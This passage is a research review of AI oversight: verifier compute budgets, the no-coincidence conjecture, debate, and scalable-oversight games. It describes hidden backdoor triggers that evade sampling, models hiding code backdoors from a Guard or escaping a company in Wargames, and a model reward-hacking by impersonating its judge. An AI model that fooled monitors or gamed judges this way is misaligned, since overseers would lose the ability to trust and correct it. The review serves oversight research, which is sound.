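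Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, explain that if the conjecture is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a system, and if it is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that AI models may contain them. The center has written that it might change its research direction if the conjecture is false. Even if the conjecture is true, researchers would still need to work out how to find the advice.

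Dunbar and Aaronson also propose a version for neural networks, in which the rare property is that no input from a chosen set makes all the outputs negative. This is a coincidence only if the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. They show that in deep, wide random networks, whether the outputs are nearly independent depends on the function each neuron applies. If the function replaces negative numbers with 0, the outputs for different inputs become more similar as the network gets deeper. Subtracting about 0.4 from the function's result, so that it averages zero, makes the outputs nearly independent.

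### Small errors and hidden triggers

Calculating a program's average output exactly is intractable in general. Suppose a program misbehaves only when it receives one particular 100-bit password. Deciding whether such a password exists is as hard as any problem in NP. The matching sampling principle avoids this difficulty by allowing an error. For ε = 0.01, the permitted error is about 10⁻¹⁷, while the probability that a random input is the password is about 10⁻³⁰. An estimate of zero is therefore accurate enough, even though the program has a backdoor.

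The center replies that it expects estimators to do far better than the standard when a program has structure, and that it plans to search for distributions of inputs that make catastrophes as likely as possible. Those distributions would have to include inputs that nobody can produce. Its example is a model that misbehaves when it sees the prime factors of a certain 2,048-bit number that nobody has factored. Both replies depend on estimators for trained networks, which don't exist yet.

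### Finding the explanation

An explanation of a program may be as hard to find as the program itself. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so that no efficient observer learns more from the code than from running it. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, reading them would give the overseer no advantage over sampling the network's outputs.

The center's answer is a second version of the matching sampling principle, in which an algorithm watches the weights change during training and builds up the explanation as it goes. The algorithm takes at most a constant times as long as the training. If it takes exactly as long, the total computation doubles. That would be a much smaller increase than in the case Christiano, Cotra and Xu feared, where people would have to rediscover through science what a network learned by gradient descent. But nobody has shown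 that such a constant exists for trained networks in general.

A short explanation can still take a lot of computation to use. AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself, is fully determined by the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. That description fits in a small program, but producing the finished network from it means repeating the training. One central idea is to supply a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

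The estimator also has to accept the explanation without verifying it. Suppose a training process tries many random settings and keeps the one with the most extreme average output. An algorithm that tracked the process can report this, but may have no short proof of it. The center allows unverified explanations because they come from the developer's own algorithm. Requiring the estimator to verify them would multiply its computing budget by the size of θ. For a network described by 10¹² bits, an estimate that took as long as 10,000 runs would then take as long as 10¹⁶ runs, which the center doesn't expect to be feasible.

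### Programs that work for no reason

One objection is that some programs might have a surprising property by pure luck, with no short explanation. Hilton, the center's vice-president of research, replied in an online discussion that the property in the conjecture is so unlikely that one wouldn't expect any circuit to have it by chance. In the center's suggested setup with n = 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits, and each has a 1 in 10^455,000 chance of having the property. Hilton adds that a reason can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof.

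This calculation treats each circuit as if it behaved at random, an assumption a sceptic would question. Neyman, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, reported that small reversible circuits with the property had very obvious structure. This is only weak evidence that a short explanation always exists, because larger circuits have room for more complicated structure.

The center suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, because a proof would have to rule out every lucky circuit. The center still thinks finding a particular verifier that probably works is realistic, even if nobody can ever prove that it does.

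## Experiments that measure what extra budget buys a verifier

The theorems bound how much computation an overseer could need in the worst case, while experiments with language models measure how much extra computation helps on average, usually on tasks where researchers already know the answers. The simplest experiments compare using a fixed budget to solve a problem many more times with using it to check the solutions a model already has.

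### Solving again or checking

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of choosing an answer after language models have written many solutions to a problem. Majority voting picks the most common final answer. In the other method, a model also writes several step-by-step checks of each solution, and the solution with the best average score is chosen.

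In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, solved 128 high-school competition problems from the MATH collection, and a copy trained to check solutions wrote the checks. With 32 checks per solution, this method matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. Earlier studies had made the same kind of comparison, which makes checking appear to require little compute.

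However, it leaves out the computation for the checks. Singhi and colleagues allowed each check to be twice as long as a solution, so one solution with 32 checks takes 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 times as much computation as a solution alone. Generating a quarter as many solutions and checking each one 32 times therefore takes about 16 times as much computation as generating the full number without checks. When they also varied the number of checks, checking still needed 8 times as much computation to match majority voting. Other models and problems gave different ratios.

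| Model and problems | Computation to match majority voting | Later gain over majority voting | Computation for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 (harder problems) | 16 times | Almost double | 256 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |

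Majority voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, because more solutions only confirm the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. A good checker can pick out a right answer that appeared only once, so checking helped most on the hardest MATH problems, with a relative gain of up to 30%. Even with a large budget, it was best to increase the number of solutions faster than the number of checks per solution. According to the fitted curves, a budget 100 times larger is best used to generate about 14 times as many solutions and check each one about 6 times as often.

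If producing one solution takes n computation, the overseer in the largest setting uses 64n to check it, so k is 64. This modestly improves average accuracy. The amount of computation needed also depends on how good the checker is, since a model trained to check achieved the same result with as little as one-sixteenth of the computation used by a model without that training.

### Verifiers in training

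Verification has a larger advantage in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025), which compares two ways of training a model to make good use of long answers. The model either copies an expert's worked solutions or writes its own and learns from a verifier's verdicts on them. Both methods get the same number of training examples and the same limit of H tokens per answer.

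The trained model has a budget of H tokens and earns a point for each token left when it finds the right answer. With H = 10,000, a model that finds the answer after 4,000 tokens earns about 6,000 points. Setlur and colleagues prove that if the number of training examples grows in proportion to H, the lead of a model trained with a verifier over one trained without grows at least as fast as √H, ignoring logarithmic factors. Raising H from 10,000 to a million therefore increases the guaranteed lead about tenfold, but the highest possible score grows a hundredfold, so the guaranteed lead becomes a smaller share of it.

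The proof assumes that the original model's solutions vary a lot in how quickly they reach the answer, which makes an expert's solutions hard to copy. It also assumes that the model has a reasonable chance of writing a solution better than its average, so that the verifier has something to reward. Setlur and colleagues found that common models meet both conditions, and their experiments with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

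This doesn't conflict with the success of majority voting at low budgets. Majority voting requires no training, so it isn't one of the methods the theorem proves inferior. The theorem also describes what happens as budgets grow, and Singhi and colleagues likewise found that verification did better at high budgets. They describe the two results as consistent. A developer could sensibly train a model with a verifier and then use majority voting to answer each question.

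Both training methods have the same budget, so k is 1 in this comparison. The advantage is in average score and comes from a different kind of feedback.

### The cap from false positives

A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits what extra attempts can achieve. In *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. They used the tests from HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, then ran the accepted programs through a much larger set of hidden tests.

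Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being right and a 2% chance of passing the tests despite being wrong. The first program to pass is then right 10 times out of 12, or about 83% of the time. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't make the first one to pass more likely to be right.

Weaker models produced more of these false positives. Some couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited attempts. Extra attempts can do harm when problems vary in difficulty, because models solve the easy ones early and later attempts go to the hard ones, where false positives are more common. If an undetected bug does four times as much harm as a correct program does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that test, even with free computation.

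Here n is the computation for one attempt and k is the number of attempts. The cap applies while the tests stay the same. Putting more computation into the tests can raise it. The hidden tests exposed the wrong programs because they covered more cases.

A smaller model can still make up for some of its missing ability with extra computation. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared a Google model with one about 14 times larger on MATH problems. The larger model takes more computation to train and to run, so the smaller one could use the whole difference to revise its answers or search for better ones with a learned verifier. If the models answer few questions relative to the amount of training, the smaller one has a lot of extra computation for each question.

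When the smaller model revised its answers, the results ranged from a relative gain of 27.8% over the larger model to a loss of 37.2%. The smaller model did best on questions it could already solve some of the time. On the hardest questions, extra computation helped little. The method also estimated each question's difficulty from 2,048 sampled answers, and Snell and colleagues didn't count that computation. An overseer smaller than the system it oversees may therefore have a workable k for ordinary questions but none for the hardest.

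### Weak guards against strong opponents

In these tests the models weren't trying to fool the verifier. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models play four games between an overseer, called the Guard, and an opponent, called Houdini:

- In Mafia, a group of Guards tries to identify the one hostile player among them.
- In Debate, the Guard judges two debaters who argue for different answers to a question.
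- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a fault in a working program and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI that tries to escape from a company, the Guard plays its monitor, and a third model decides what happens.

They rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. For general ability, they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They then fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each role, and used these to estimate how often oversight would succeed if Houdini's general score were 400 points higher than the Guard's.

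| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. The estimates also assume the best possible chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the risk of failure compounds, as errors do in iterated amplification. Engels and colleagues tested single steps and calculated the results for chains, which could change if errors carry over from one step to the next.

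In Backdoor Code, general ability helped Houdini much more than it helped the Guard. Stronger Houdinis won more often mainly because they produced working backdoors more often. Their working backdoors were no more likely than weaker models' to get past the Guard.

These numbers don't translate into a value of k, because n here would be Houdini's general score and nobody knows how much computation would make up for 400 Elo points. They are also averages over many games in which the model was prompted to play the opponent. A system that could wait for its best opportunity might do better.

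### Paying for a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposes an answer and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. In the basic version, called consultancy, the proposer argues for its own answer. In debate, a critic as strong as the proposer also tells the judge whether it agrees and why.

The score in the table gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The percentages show how many problems each model solves alone.

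| Problems | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
| Abstract puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
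| Abstract puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

The three large gains are statistically significant, though the gain for the largest Qwen model fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three pairings, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. A reduction of that size can considerably raise the accuracy that repeated attempts can reach. Suppose one attempt in five is right and the judge accepts every right answer. Cutting the share of wrong answers it accepts from 20% to 10% then raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 56% to 71%.

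The critic helped only when it recognised correct answers better than the judge did and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings with no gain, the judges checked less once they had a critic. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time. With a critic, that fell to 16% to 31%. Extra help can therefore replace an overseer's own work instead of adding to it.

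If n is the computation behind the proposer's answer, the overseer's budget is the judge's work plus the critic's, and k is probably small. Spending more by adding rebuttals made little difference, since the judges in the three successful pairings reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. On programming problems, Elasky and colleagues also replaced the critic with a second consultant, but this still did worse than debate. These results are again averages, and they come from judging finished answers rather than from training.

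### Cutting the judge's budget during training

Training is a harder test because the model can learn which mistakes the judge makes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on maths problems with rewards from a fixed, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

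Kenton and colleagues then reduced the judge's budget by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge deteriorated fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the model could also reply to the critic. When the model could reply, training with the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the full-strength judge and a critic. More computation by the stronger model can thus partly make up for less computation by the judge. With the full-strength judge, letting the model reply did not help.

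A larger budget for the critic didn't always help. Without a word limit, the critic wrote ever longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who picked the best of several attempts as a stand-in for training. They found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic in this way added little.

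In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the correct answers. It learned to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn to convince the judge. Even a critic with enough computation to find the right answer may therefore fail to convince the judge of it.

In this study, n is the computation used by the model being trained, and the judge has less. The critic is the same model in a different role, so it brings the overseer's side closer to n. Debate also took more training steps to peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. All the accuracy figures are averages.

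### Adding more judges

A developer could also use the extra budget for a panel of judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Panels of three to seven weaker models then discussed the debate or voted on it. No version of the panel significantly improved the group's accuracy, even with more judges.

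People did better. Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, and weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups from 45.8% to 65.3%. (The study deliberately included many people who started with false beliefs.)

As with repeated questions in amplification, a vote can't correct mistakes that the judges share, and discussion can make things worse. In panels of identical models, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. If n is one judge's work, then k is the size of the panel, and a k of 7 did not reliably improve average accuracy for these models.

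### Accuracy and dominance

An overseer can be much more accurate than a system without dominating it. Suppose an experimenter asks only whether each of the 80 code changes in version 2 of the earlier table probably contains a backdoor. The overseer judges 72 correctly and the system 62, but the system's estimates still contain information that the overseer lacks. In version 1, where the overseer does dominate the system on these estimates, it also judges 72 correctly, so its accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases.

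Average accuracy is also a poor measure of rare failures. Even a test as large as Elasky and colleagues' 976 programming problems can miss them, as can random spot checks. Training can then push a model towards the answers that the judge gets wrong, as it did when Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic.

Developers least need this kind of oversight on tasks with known answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to resist plausible but wrong arguments on questions of value or open-ended research. Even in maths, the study's accuracy measure covers only the final answer, which a model can reach through faulty reasoning.

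Researchers would need to know what the system knows to test dominance directly, and that is what the overseer is supposed to find out. Backdoor Code comes closest to a direct test because Houdini has to supply the input that triggers its hidden fault, and researchers can see whether the Guard notices that something is wrong. If a Guard caught every such backdoor, the result would be useful, but it would cover only secrets that researchers had told the system to keep.
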